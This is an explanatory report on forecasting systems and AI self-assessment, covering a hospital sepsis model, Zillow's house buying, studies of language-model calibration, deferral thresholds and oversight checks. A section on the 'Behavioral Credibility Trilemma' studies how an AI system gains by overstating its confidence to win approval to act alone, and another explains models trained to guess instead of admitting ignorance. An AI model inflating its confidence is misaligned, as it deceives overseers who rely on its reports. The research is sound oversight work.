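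Daily Oracle doesn't test people who lack recent news. Someone who stopped reading the news for four years would presumably also get worse at predicting it. A fairer comparison is between people and systems that both have current information, and by the summer of 2026 the best bots had matched Metaculus's professionals under those conditions. A city that installs a forecasting system and leaves it unchanged for ten years should not expect it to keep matching them.

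### A sepsis alarm in a new hospital

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early antibiotics save lives. Epic, a large American supplier of hospital software, sold a model to predict sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it before outsiders had published much about its accuracy. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays.

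Epic had reported that its sepsis model would give a patient with sepsis a higher score than one without it 76–83% of the time. Wong and colleagues found that it did so 63% of the time (guessing would give 50%). The model raised an alert in 18% of stays but caught only a third of the 2,552 sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were right. It did find 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated in time, about one for every 38 alerts.

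The model therefore caught some cases that doctors had missed, but it left many more for them to find themselves. A later Michigan study, by Fahad Kamran and colleagues in 2024, suggests that the model's predictions also relied partly on doctors' own suspicions. Doctors order a blood culture when they already suspect an infection. The model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when the researchers counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, but only 53% of the time when they counted just those made before anybody had ordered a blood culture.

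A change of hospital is only one possible reason for the gap between 63% and Epic's figures. Epic and the Michigan researchers also defined sepsis differently. Epic disputed the findings. Hospitals chose what score would trigger an alert, and they also chose to rely on the model before testing it locally. Testing it on a sample of past patients would have revealed the problem. In 2022 Epic revised the model and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before using it. That should reduce the mismatch between hospitals, but it can't prepare the model for a new disease.

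### Zillow's houses

In 2018 Zillow, an American property website, began buying houses to repair and resell, using an algorithm to help set its offers. In November 2021 it announced that it would close the business and cut about a quarter of its staff. It had bought 9,680 houses in the previous quarter and sold 3,032, and it lowered its valuation of the houses it still held by $304 million. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed the difficulty of forecasting house prices.

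House prices had risen unusually fast during the pandemic, and their growth slowed in the second half of 2021. A company using an algorithm trained on the boom would pay too much for houses it had to sell months later. Even in a stable market, a company tends to buy the houses it has overvalued, because owners are more likely to accept offers that are too high. Suppose half of its valuations are 5% too high and half are 5% too low, so a test on all houses would show no average error. If 60% of owners accept the high offers and 20% accept the low ones, three quarters of the houses it buys will be overpriced, and it will overpay by 2.5% on average.

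Managers made the error more expensive. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that they had raised offers in order to buy houses faster and catch up with a rival, Opendoor. They also chose to hold thousands of houses at once, so one mistake about the market affected all of them.

Opendoor also used algorithms but avoided a comparable loss in 2021, which suggests that Zillow's choices mattered as much as automated pricing did. Then mortgage rates rose sharply, and Opendoor lost more than $1 billion in 2022. Nobody has published a comparison with human buyers who valued the same houses at the same time, so these losses don't show that people would have foreseen the turn in the market. Traditional estate agents lost less on each overpriced house mainly because they never owned it.

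## Experiments on language models judging their own answers

FourCastNet's output did not indicate that it was underestimating the strongest cyclones. Users can ask a language model how sure it is, though, and researchers can check its replies on thousands of questions with known answers. Researchers can measure a model's confidence in several ways, and the same model can appear confident by one measure and uncertain by another.

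### Five ways to read a model's confidence

Suppose someone asks a model what year the Queen opened the Thames Barrier. The answer is 1984, although the barrier had been operational since 1982.

A language model writes one token at a time and calculates a probability for every token that could come next. If it gives "1984" a probability of 70% and "1982" a probability of 20%, researchers can treat 70% as its confidence in 1984. This works well for multiple-choice questions, where the whole answer is one letter. In free text, the probability measures how likely the model is to write those exact words. The model may split its probability between "1984" and "It opened in 1984", so the probability of either wording can be lower than its confidence in the year.

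The simplest method is to ask the model for a percentage showing how confident it is in its answer. Anyone can do this with any chatbot, even if its developer keeps the token probabilities private. But the model generates the percentage as text, so it need not match the token probabilities.

Much of this research started with *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, which Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2022. They showed a model an answer it had proposed, asked whether the answer was true, and measured the probability the model gave to "True". This probability reflects the model's confidence in the claim rather than in a particular wording of it. They found that large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. The models also judged an answer better after seeing several of their other attempts at the same question.

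Researchers can also ask the same question several times, with some randomness in the replies, and count how often the answers agree. If four out of five replies give 1984, the agreement is 80%. A refinement called semantic entropy groups replies that mean the same thing and measures how widely the replies are spread across the groups. Both methods measure consistency, so a model that has learned the wrong year, 1982, from a misleading source may still appear certain.

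A model can also predict whether it will succeed before it tries, which is useful when the attempt is slow, expensive or risky. Kadavath and colleagues trained models to estimate the probability that they knew an answer, without proposing one. The skill partly carried over to new kinds of question, but the estimates were less well calibrated on those questions.

*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) compared how well several of these signals separate the mathematics questions that Qwen3-4B, a small open model, can solve from those it cannot. The comparison used macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives equal weight to recognising each kind of question. A model that attempts every question scores below 0.5.

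| Signal | What the model must write first | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Best untrained prediction from the question alone | nothing | 0.57 |
| Lowest token probability in the answer | one answer | 0.76 |
| Semantic entropy | five answers | 0.75 |
| Agreement between answers | five answers | 0.78 |

Without special training, the model's predictions from the question alone were hardly useful. One attempt at an answer revealed nearly as much as five.

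### Why models guess instead of admitting ignorance

Language models often state falsehoods fluently and with no sign of doubt, which researchers call hallucination. In an influential paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models guess because both training and grading reward it. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI.

In the first stage of training, a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. If someone asks it for a person's birthday that never appeared in that text, it may give each of 365 dates an equal probability. Those probabilities are calibrated, but when the model writes an answer it picks one date, and it will be wrong 364 times out of 365.

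Kalai and colleagues make this precise by comparing two tasks, writing true statements and telling true statements from false ones. Anyone can turn a model that writes into a model that judges, by accepting a statement if the model gives it more than a certain probability. If nobody can tell true from false on some subject, a model fitted to the training text must therefore write falsehoods about it. Roughly,

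$$\text{error rate in writing} \gtrsim 2 \times \text{error rate in judging}$$

where the judging test is half true statements and half random false ones. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the error rate in writing should be at least about the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning is that many facts seen once are a sign of many others never seen at all.

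This limit applies to models that closely match their training text. Kalai and colleagues point out that hallucination is still avoidable, because a program could look up answers in a fixed database and otherwise reply "I don't know". Developers train models further after the first stage, partly to reduce false statements. For this later training, the argument is about grading.

Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions. Each can answer 60 of them correctly and has a 25% chance of guessing right on each of the other 40. The first model always guesses, so on average it gets 70 right and 30 wrong. The second answers "I don't know" to those 40, so it gets 60 right and none wrong.

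| Grading rule | Model that guesses | Model that admits ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point if right, otherwise 0 | 70 | 60 |
| The same, minus 1 for each wrong answer | 40 | 60 |
| The same, minus 3 for each wrong answer | −20 | 60 |

Under the usual scoring rule, a model that guesses when unsure scores higher than one that admits ignorance, even if it knows nothing more. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for admitting ignorance, while the tenth may give a little. Developers who want to lead these rankings therefore have a reason to train models that guess.

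They propose telling the model a threshold $t$, such as "answer only if you are more than 75% confident", and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. A model whose answer has a probability $p$ of being right then gains by answering if

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0$$

which is true exactly when $p > t$. A threshold of 50% gives a penalty of 1 and one of 75% gives a penalty of 3. (The paper prints 2 for the latter, which does not fit its own formula.) The rule does for the choice between answering and abstaining roughly what a proper scoring rule does for a stated probability.

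A result for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, fits this account. According to the blog Live in the Future, the testing company Artificial Analysis found that the model had the highest accuracy yet on its AA-Omniscience knowledge test, 57%, and a hallucination rate of nearly 90%. This means that when the model didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer nearly 90% of the time and declined to answer the rest. Out of 100 questions, that is 57 right, nearly 40 wrong and only about five declined.

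The argument explains why models have an incentive to guess, but not how much of any model's guessing comes from that incentive. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, accepts that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. There is some evidence that later training can make a model's probabilities less accurate. OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show good calibration on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and worse calibration after it. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a new version of the argument published in *Nature* in May 2026, reports that hallucinations persist even in the most advanced models.

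### Predicting success at longer tasks

Most early experiments used single questions, where a wrong answer has minor consequences. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), Barkan, Black and Sourbut studied tasks where failure has serious consequences. They first asked models for the probability that they would solve each of 1,140 short Python programming problems, and separately had the models attempt the problems. They switched off the hidden reasoning that some models do before replying, because a model could otherwise solve the problem before predicting its success.

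Every model was overconfident, but most were somewhat better than chance at predicting which problems they would solve. The measure, also used for the sepsis alarm, is the probability that a solved problem received higher confidence than a failed one, where guessing gives 50%. Newer and larger models were not generally better at this, although Claude models improved from one version to the next.

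In a second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine contracts in a row, each paying $1 if the model solved a problem and costing it $1 if it failed. They chose problems so that the model could solve half of them. Accepting every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, while accepting only those the model would solve would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered. The model was told the result after each attempt and could still see all earlier contracts.

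GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and made roughly no profit. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had cut the share it accepted to about half, and its profits rose. It did not get better at telling which problems it could solve. It could do this to some extent from the start, but had made little use of it because it accepted too many contracts. If a model accepts half the contracts and succeeds at 65% of those, it earns 0.5 × (0.65 − 0.35), or 15 cents per contract offered, while a model that accepts half at random still earns nothing.

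All the models made decisions that roughly maximised expected utility, given their own estimates and some aversion to risk. They failed because those estimates were too high. After nine contracts, every model's average estimate was still above 50%.

The last experiment used 499 repair jobs on real software from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. A model could take up to 70 actions per job, such as running a test or editing a file, and re-estimated its chance of success after each one. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, although Barkan and colleagues had expected the estimates to improve as the model learned more about the job. The models' confidence rose quickly on jobs they would complete, but it also rose slowly on jobs they would fail, so late in a job their estimates separated the two less well than at the start. Several of the models recovered when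 asked to reflect on the finished work.

Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in this experiment, became much less overconfident as it worked. Four of the ten models distinguished success from failure significantly better at the end than after their first action. Reasoning models did no better than the others, and sometimes worse.

These experiments count a job as failed if the solution fails the benchmark's tests. A test that rejects correct work would make a model look more overconfident than it is. Such errors could explain part of a constant gap between confidence and success rate, but not why the gap grew during a job. An organisation that lets a model work alone for hours should therefore not treat its rising confidence as a sign of progress.

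### Training a model to recognise its limits

Yang and colleagues tested whether training could improve such predictions. Before answering a question, a model had to choose between solving it and handing it to a stronger system. To determine the right choice, they had the model attempt each question five times. They counted a mathematics question as solvable if at least one attempt was correct. For science questions, they required three correct attempts because the questions were multiple-choice and easier to guess.

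Yang and colleagues trained six open models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Some versions learned by imitating examples of the right decision, with or without an explanation. Others learned by reinforcement, writing their own reasoning and receiving +1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one. Training can change what a model can solve, so they retested every model's ability afterwards and judged its decisions against the new results. The table shows averages across the six models.

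| Training | Macro F1, maths | Solving ability kept, maths | Macro F1, science | Solving ability kept, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 100% | 0.48 | 100% |
| Imitation, decision only | 0.48 | 33.7% | 0.39 | 19.9% |
| Imitation, with the model's own explanations | 0.71 | 88.4% | 0.61 | 87.6% |
| Imitation, with a stronger model's explanations | 0.71 | 90.5% | 0.62 | 82.6% |
| Reinforcement | 0.82 | 100.8% | 0.64 | 102.0% |

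Models that imitated bare decisions lost most of their ability to solve problems, so the limits they had learned to recognize were out of date. Reinforcement learning improved self-assessment without this loss. In science, it improved self-assessment only slightly more than imitation with explanations did, and slightly less for the largest model, so its main benefit in science was preserving the ability to solve problems.

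A model can more easily attempt the right number of questions than pick the right ones. After learning from a stronger model's explanations, Qwen3-4B chose to attempt 82.4% of the mathematics questions and could solve 81.8%, but only 79.0% of its decisions about whether to attempt a question were correct. Attempting every question would have raised that to 81.8%. The version trained by reinforcement made 87.8% of its decisions correctly. Matching the overall rate without picking the right questions is like having good calibration but poor resolution, except that the model gives decisions instead of probabilities.

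The training also transferred to other subjects to some extent. Models trained only on mathematics or science became better at choosing which of 722 Python problems to attempt. The best macro F1 rose from 0.36 to 0.64 for one model and from 0.41 to 0.63 for another, and their programming ability did not suffer. They were still too willing to attempt problems: after training on mathematics, the smaller model chose to attempt 83% of them and solved 58% at the first try. Transfer from mathematics to science was weaker, and for Qwen3-4B reinforcement did no better there than imitation.

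A model might do well at this by learning which problems are hard for everyone. To check, Yang and colleagues compared each model's decisions with its own success rate and with that of an unrelated model. When they controlled for the other model's success, the decisions still had a correlation of 0.22 to 0.32 with the model's own success. When they controlled for the model's own success instead, the correlation with the other model's was only 0.04 to 0.09. The models had therefore learned a limited amount about themselves specifically.

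For Qwen3-4B on mathematics, reinforcement learning reached a macro F1 of 0.80, compared with 0.78 for agreement between five answers. Developers who can run five attempts therefore gain little accuracy from the training. The training does save them the computation for those attempts, because the trained model needs only about 150 tokens to decide.

### Separating self-knowledge from skill

When a task is easy for a model, the model has an advantage in judging its own answers, because its few errors tend to fall on unclear cases, where its confidence is low anyway. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) uses a method from psychology that adjusts for this advantage.

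Sensitivity to one's own errors differs from general over- or underconfidence, much as resolution differs from calibration. For example, someone who gives every right answer a confidence of 100% and every wrong answer 99% has perfect sensitivity but terrible calibration.

The method starts with the task itself. Suppose a model has to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. It labels 84% of the positive reviews as positive, which is its hit rate, and 16% of the negative ones, which is its false-alarm rate. Its sensitivity at the task is

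$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

where $z$ converts a percentage into standard deviations on a normal curve. Here $d'$ is about 1 − (−1) = 2. Next, the researchers look only at how well the model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. They work out what $d'$ an ideal judge, who wastes no information, would need to produce the same separation. This is called meta-$d'$. If it comes to 1.5, the model's confidence uses information worth 1.5 out of 2, a ratio of 0.75. A ratio of 1 means that the confidence reflects everything the model used to answer.

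The usual measure of how well a model judges its own answers is the probability that a right answer received more confidence than a wrong one, but this also depends on skill at the task. For an ideal judge with no bias, telling apart two equally common kinds of case, it is about 66% when $d'$, which measures task skill, is 1 and about 90% when $d'$ is 3, even though the judge assesses its own answers equally well at both skill levels.

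Servajean and Servajean tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 on three tasks: judging whether a text is positive, whether a sentence was spoken or written, and whether a sentence was missing a "the". Each model answered 10,000 or 20,000 items per task and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. The ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90, so all three models' confidence ratings helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but none of the models used all the information available to it.

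The two measures disagreed in one comparison. DeepSeek's confidence on positive and negative texts was more informative than Mistral's on spoken and written sentences by the usual measure. Mistral's was better by the ratio, and DeepSeek's apparent advantage came from having an easier task. The usual measure still matters for deciding which answers to double-check, since it describes how well confidence will pick out the errors. The ratio is more useful for judging whether a model's self-knowledge has room to improve.

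The method was designed for tasks with two possible answers, and it assumes that evidence is normally distributed. It also deliberately leaves out calibration, so a model with a ratio near 1 could still be very overconfident. A planner who relies on a model's "90%" needs the model to be well calibrated as well as to have a ratio near 1.

### Recent models and people

Language models in 2026 still tend to rate their own work highly whether or not it is good. *AstroAlertBench* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gave models 1,500 alerts from a telescope survey, each with three small images and some measurements. The models classified each alert as a supernova, an asteroid, a variable star, an active galaxy or a fault in the image, and scored their own reasoning from 0 to 5.

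Of 13 model configurations, 11 gave themselves an average score of at least 4 out of 5 on more than 90% of the alerts. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest average self-score, 4.89, and was right 41.9% of the time. Claude Opus 4.7 had the lowest, 3.99, and was the most accurate, at 60.6% with extended reasoning and 48.9% without. The self-scores rate the quality of an argument and are not probabilities, so a score of 4.89 does not mean a 98% chance of being right. But scores this high and uniform are little help in finding the errors.

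Human experts were right on 30.7% of alerts, compared with 20% for guessing. The margin of error implies that they judged about 75 alerts, while the models judged 1,500. Neither the experts nor the models could see how an object's brightness changed on later nights. The result suggests that the best models were more accurate than the experts on this narrow task, but it doesn't show whether the experts were better at recognizing their own wrong answers.

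Woo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Constrained Diagnostics for Evaluating LLM Self-Evaluation*, report a less encouraging result for 13 mostly small models. Each model wrote two solutions to a problem, chose the better one and stated its confidence in the choice. Over 17,420 choices, average confidence was only half a percentage point higher for right choices than for wrong ones. In 21 of 52 combinations of model and dataset, average confidence was higher for wrong choices.

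The study probably makes self-assessment look worse than it is. Three other AI systems decided which solution was better, and all three agreed in only 53–75% of cases. If both solutions are correct, there may be no better one. The models tested are also far weaker than the leading ones of 2026. The study's more durable point is that a model can look well calibrated overall but be overconfident in one subject and underconfident in another, just as a 90% margin of error for tides could be right overall but miss most storm surges.

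Few studies have compared models directly with people, and their results differ. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Yin, Sun and colleagues, 2023) tested 20 models, including GPT-3, and found them considerably worse than people at recognising the limits of their knowledge. Barkan and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Trent Cash and three co-authors, who asked people and models how confident they were in their answers to trivia questions and in their identification of hand-drawn pictures. The models' confidence was typically at least as accurate as people's. Models had improved between the two studies, but the tasks also differed, so the results do not establish a trend.

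Another study that Barkan and colleagues cite, by Chenjun Xu and colleagues, found that question difficulty affected models' calibration less than people's. Both 2025 studies found that many models were more overconfident after answering than before, which matches the behaviour of the Claude Sonnet models on long repair jobs. The average person is also a low standard, because most people are poorly calibrated and only a small minority are very good. A comparison with superforecasters would be more informative for a planner than one with volunteers answering trivia.

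### Correcting confidence with past outcomes

If a model is consistently overconfident, its users can correct its numbers without retraining it. The most common method is Platt scaling, which the computer scientist John Platt proposed in 1999. It replaces a stated probability $p$ with a corrected one, $p'$:

$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'} = a\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p} + b$$

The values of $a$ and $b$ are those that would have worked best on past forecasts whose outcomes are known. If $a$ is below 1, the correction pulls forecasts towards 50%, and if it is above 1, it pushes them towards 0 or 100%. A nonzero $b$ shifts them all up or down. With $a = 0.6$ and $b = 0$, a forecast of 90% becomes 79%, and 99% becomes 94%.

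Metaculus applied Platt scaling to bots' forecasts from the first two quarters of 2025, which improved their Brier score by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions and by 0.005 on multiple-choice ones. The gain on yes-or-no questions is as large as that from removing an error of about 13 percentage points from every forecast (0.126² is 0.016), and is close to the superforecasters' lead over the market price on ForecastBench.

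The correction leaves the order of the forecasts unchanged as long as $a$ is positive, so it improves calibration but cannot improve how well a model separates likely events from unlikely ones. Foster and Hart's method of replacing each forecast with the frequency of past events is similar, but it needs a separate correction for every level of confidence. Platt scaling estimates only two numbers, so it can work with far fewer outcomes if the true pattern of errors is about as simple as the formula.

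Those outcomes must come from similar cases. Suppose somebody fits $a = 0.6$ on political questions, where the model is overconfident, and then applies it to tides, where the model's 90% forecasts come true 90% of the time. The correction lowers those forecasts to 79% and worsens their Brier score by about 0.012. Fitting the numbers requires outcomes because a model's own output cannot in general reveal its calibration error, as Wang's *The Verification Tax* argues.

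In 2024, Long Phan and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety reported that their forecasting system had a Brier score of 0.0934 on 177 past Metaculus questions, slightly better than the human crowd's 0.0952. That advantage depended on Platt scaling, a small correction to the system's probabilities. Without it, the system scored 0.0999, worse than the crowd, and nobody had applied the same correction to the crowd's forecasts. Danny Halawi then tested the system on other questions and did not find the advantage. Information about the outcomes may also have leaked into the system's searches, so the scaling does not necessarily explain why the advantage disappeared.

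London could fit $a$ and $b$ for next-day tide forecasts within a few months and refit them every year as the sea rises. If it applied the same correction to forecasts for 2120, it would be assuming that they are as overconfident as the next-day forecasts.

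## Letting a system's confidence decide when it acts alone

London could let a forecasting system close the Thames Barrier by itself whenever its confidence is high enough, and have it pass every other case to the duty officer, which researchers call deferral. The city would have to choose a confidence threshold, and the right one depends on how much harm errors and deferrals would cause.

### When acting alone is worth the risk

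Suppose a wrong action costs 10 and a deferral costs 1. If the system has a probability $p$ of being right, acting alone has an expected cost of $10(1-p)$. It should therefore act when

$$10(1-p) < 1, \quad\text{that is, when } p > 0.9$$

In general, a system should act alone when its chance of error is below the loss from deferring divided by the loss from an error. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) traces this kind of rule to C. K. Chow's 1970 work.

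Chow's rule needs accurate probabilities. Suppose the system reports 95% confidence in cases where it is right only 80% of the time. Its estimated cost of acting is 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 per case, less than the deferral cost of 1, so it acts. The actual average cost is 10 × 0.2 = 2, twice the cost of deferring.

The expected loss from deferring a case includes the officer's mistakes as well as her time. Suppose a mistake counts as a loss of 10 and her time as 0.4. If she gets 6% of the deferred cases wrong, the expected loss per case is 0.4 + 0.6 = 1. If those cases are so hard that she gets 20% wrong, it is 2.4, and the system should act whenever its chance of error is below 24%. Under deep uncertainty, the officer may know no more than the system does, so the system's low confidence alone doesn't justify deferral.

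Language models can at least respond to stated risks. Servajean and Servajean gave three models tasks with two possible answers and sometimes warned that one answer carried a high risk. All three adjusted their decisions in the appropriate direction. The models could not defer, so the experiment tested their caution but not their use of Chow's rule.

Kotte also calculates how much deferral a target requires. If a share $\mu$ of a system's answers are wrong and its users will accept errors in at most a share $\alpha$ of the answers it gives, it must defer at least

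$$\frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

of all cases. With 24% wrong and a target of 10%, the minimum is 15.6%. Deferring 15.6 wrong answers out of every 100 leaves 8.4 wrong among 84.4, which is 10%. A system can reach this minimum only if its confidence picks out nothing but errors, so a real one has to defer more.

### When confidence earns autonomy

A proper scoring rule rewards a system for reporting its actual probability estimate, but the system may also gain from being allowed to act. Suppose it must report at least 0.90 to get approval, and its estimate is 0.85. Under the Brier score, reporting 0.90 worsens its expected score by (0.90 − 0.85)² = 0.0025, so any bonus for approval larger than that gives it an incentive to overstate its confidence.

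| What the system believes | Expected loss from reporting 0.90 |
|---|---|
| 0.89 | 0.0001 |
| 0.85 | 0.0025 |
| 0.80 | 0.0100 |
| 0.70 | 0.0400 |

Developers create a non-monetary bonus if they train a system to finish as many tasks as possible without interruption.

Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, prove an impossibility theorem about such arrangements. In their model, a system chooses an action and reports its confidence, and an overseer approves the action with a probability that depends on the report. The system knows its true chance of success, but the overseer does not. The theorem says that no system can always do all of the following:

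- choose the action with the highest expected reward
- report its true chance of success
- get approval to act.

The theorem requires a strictly proper score for the reports. It also requires at least one case where the best action's true chance of success is below the approval threshold, defined as the lowest report that gets approval at least half the time. For example, if the best action has an 85% chance of success and the threshold is 90%, an honest system reports 85% and will probably be refused.

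With a sharp confidence threshold for acting alone, a system can achieve any two of three goals: reporting its confidence honestly, avoiding refusals, and choosing the most valuable action. It can report honestly and accept refusals, or overstate its confidence to avoid them. It can also choose a safer but less valuable action that honestly passes the threshold, provided one always exists.

The impossibility follows almost directly from the definitions, because a threshold that never stopped an honest system would be useless. London would lose little by giving up full autonomy. The incentive to overstate confidence is more troubling, because it makes the reported confidence that the threshold relies on less reliable.

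The theorem also uses a strict form of calibration, in which the reported confidence must be right for each case separately. Suppose the best action has an 85% chance of success in half the cases and 97% in the other half. A system that always reports 91% is calibrated in the ordinary sense, always takes the best action and always gets approval. Lovén and colleagues acknowledge that the impossibility result then no longer holds. But the overseer can no longer tell which cases are riskier, and an ordinary calibration test would not reveal this.

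Overstated confidence is also slow to detect. An overseer needs about 250 outcomes to have an 80% chance of noticing that a system reporting 90% confidence is right only 85% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The number needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap between reported confidence and actual accuracy, so a gap half as large takes nearly four times as many outcomes.

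An overseer who knows the size of the bonus, $b$, can compensate by raising the threshold. To approve only actions with a true chance of at least $p_{\min}$, the overseer sets it at

$$r_0 = p_{\min} + \sqrt{b}$$

With a bonus of 0.0025 and a standard of 0.90, the threshold becomes 0.95. A system whose confidence is 0.90 breaks even by reporting 0.95, while one whose confidence is 0.85 would lose 0.01, which is more than the bonus. The overseer therefore approves the right actions even though some reports are inflated. But if the bonus is above 0.01, the formula puts the threshold above 100%. The formula also assumes that the bonus is the same in every case.

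Lovén and colleagues propose two solutions, both of which give up full autonomy. In the first, enforced commitment, the overseer decides in advance which tasks the system may do alone, requires it to report its confidence honestly, and sends all other tasks to someone competent. This assumes that someone can enforce honesty, which is the main difficulty. In the second, a separate critic reports the confidence. The critic's score depends only on accuracy, so approving an action doesn't raise it, but the critic needs as much information about the action's chances as the acting system has. This seems more practical, although a developer who keeps whichever critic approves the most tasks would reintroduce the reward for approval.

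They also ran an experiment with three small open models on 100 tasks. For each task, a program picked one of up to 32 answers by combining the Brier score with a bonus for confidence above a threshold. With the largest bonus, the main model's Brier score was 41% worse than with no bonus. This confirms the arithmetic, but because the researchers built the bonus into the program that picked the answers, it does not show that a model learns to overstate its confidence during training. They leave that question open.

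### Thresholds in a new setting

Even if a system reports its confidence accurately, its threshold for acting alone can be wrong once conditions change. Conformal risk control, which is related to the method used to calculate the tide forecasts' margin of error, sets such thresholds using labelled cases. According to *Automatically Adaptive Conformal Risk Control* (2024), it keeps the expected loss at or below a chosen level if the labelled cases and new cases are exchangeable.

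Kotte used versions of it to decide when six open language models should answer. On new cases from the same dataset, the most powerful version missed its target in 1 of 409 tests where it had certified a threshold. But it could certify a threshold in only about 11% of configurations.

Kotte then set thresholds on one dataset and used them on another, for example moving from one collection of trivia questions to a harder one. The models missed the target error rate of 10% in 14 of 16 transfers. A method that adjusts the threshold after each outcome also missed it in 14 transfers, at all seven adjustment speeds Kotte tried.

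The adaptive method did much better when conditions changed gradually. There it missed the target in 1 of 25 tests, compared with 15 for a fixed threshold. (The formula in the paper would make a system act more often after mistakes, but these results suggest that the experiments used the correct version.)

The adaptive method learns outcomes only for the cases the system handles itself, so after a change it must risk errors to find out whether the system's confidence still predicts its accuracy. Kotte proves that no method with this limited feedback can guarantee its target under arbitrary change unless it never acts.

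A monitor that also learned the outcomes of deferred cases did not miss the target in any of the 16 transfers. It continually tests whether the system's answers would have met the target, and defers whenever it cannot certify that they would. It therefore detects failure from outcomes as they arrive, not from the model's confidence. The monitor can also avoid missing the target by deferring almost every case. Kotte's evidence that it is useful comes from easier data, where it let the models answer 65–97% of cases.

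A system can keep its errors low by deferring almost every case. *Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires a system to answer a minimum share of cases as well as keep its errors below a limit. The method either certifies that a confidence threshold meets both requirements or refuses to certify it. In 1,024 simulated settings, it never certified a threshold that failed either requirement. It certified a threshold in 583 settings when given the exact change in the mix of cases, but in only 8 when it had to estimate the change from data. It also refused to certify a question-answering system moved from Wikipedia to news articles.

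The method's guarantee assumes that only the mix of cases changes, and that each kind of case stays as hard as before. If the sea's behaviour changes, the same tide readings may be followed by different floods, and the guarantee no longer holds.

### The person who receives the case

Simulations of deferral usually assume that people decide deferred cases as they would have without AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this assumption with 259 clinicians in nine US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether to treat each for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease.

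Without AI, the clinicians made the right treatment decision 62% of the time on the conditions that the AI tended to get wrong. When they saw its wrong predictions, their accuracy fell to 50%. Another group saw the message "the model defers to you" instead, which restored part of the lost accuracy. But these clinicians were significantly more likely than clinicians without AI to leave a condition untreated when it needed treatment, especially if they had not used AI at work before. They had all confirmed beforehand that a deferral did not mean the patient lacked the condition.

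The test favoured deferral because the researchers used the known diagnoses to withhold every wrong prediction, which no system could do from its own confidence. The cases without AI also always came first, so tiredness or practice may have affected the comparison. Still, the result is good evidence that a deferral message can change a person's judgement.

People also reject good advice, as most of the bail judges in Angelova and colleagues' study did when they overruled the algorithm. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode*, describe the "out-of-the-loop error", in which someone who has not been following a task may lack the awareness to take it over when the automation fails. If London's system handled every ordinary tide for ten years and deferred to the duty officer only in the worst storm, the officer would have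 little recent practice.

Irons and colleagues report the hypothesis that people and AI do better together when they make different kinds of errors. They also need a good way to settle disagreements. Suppose the officer is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases and the system in 85, and their errors are unrelated. Both will be right in 68 cases, both wrong in 3, and they will disagree in 29. The system is right in 17 of those 29, so the pair beats the system only if the officer settles at least 18 of them correctly. Tossing a coin would settle 14 or 15 correctly on average, leaving the pair worse than the system alone.

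In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments and found that human–AI combinations did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combinations tended to do better than either alone when the people were better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. So keeping a person involved is most likely to improve accuracy when that person is already the better judge. Under deep uncertainty, London may not know whether its officer is the better judge.

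### Checks that do not rest on the system's word

Outside checks can reveal overconfidence whether it comes from an incentive or an honest mistake. The simplest check is to record every forecast before the outcome is known and score it later. The record has to include the cases that the system deferred or dropped. Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, points out that an error rate based only on the cases a system keeps doesn't account for the ones it discarded. Suppose a system that reviews software reports 100 faults, 80 of them real. If it drops 40 reports, 25 of them real, its error rate falls from 20% to about 8%, but that figure leaves out the 25 real faults it dropped.

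Recorded forecasts work well for tides but poorly for a barrier that has to last until 2120, because the city would probably replace the system before its forecast could be scored. Delay also weakens the incentive to be honest, because the reward for approval comes long before any penalty. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a penalty of 0.0025 due in eighty years counts as about 0.0002 today.

Independent labels keep a system's accuracy from being judged by the system itself or its developer. Kwon cites guidance from the US standards agency NIST that calls for regular assessments by independent assessors or by experts who did not develop the system. A gauge can provide the label for a tide, but the most extreme surges are too rare to provide enough labels. Engineers can use a simulation or a panel's judgement instead, but such a label is itself a forecast, and the system may agree with it only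 because both rely on the same assumption about the sea.

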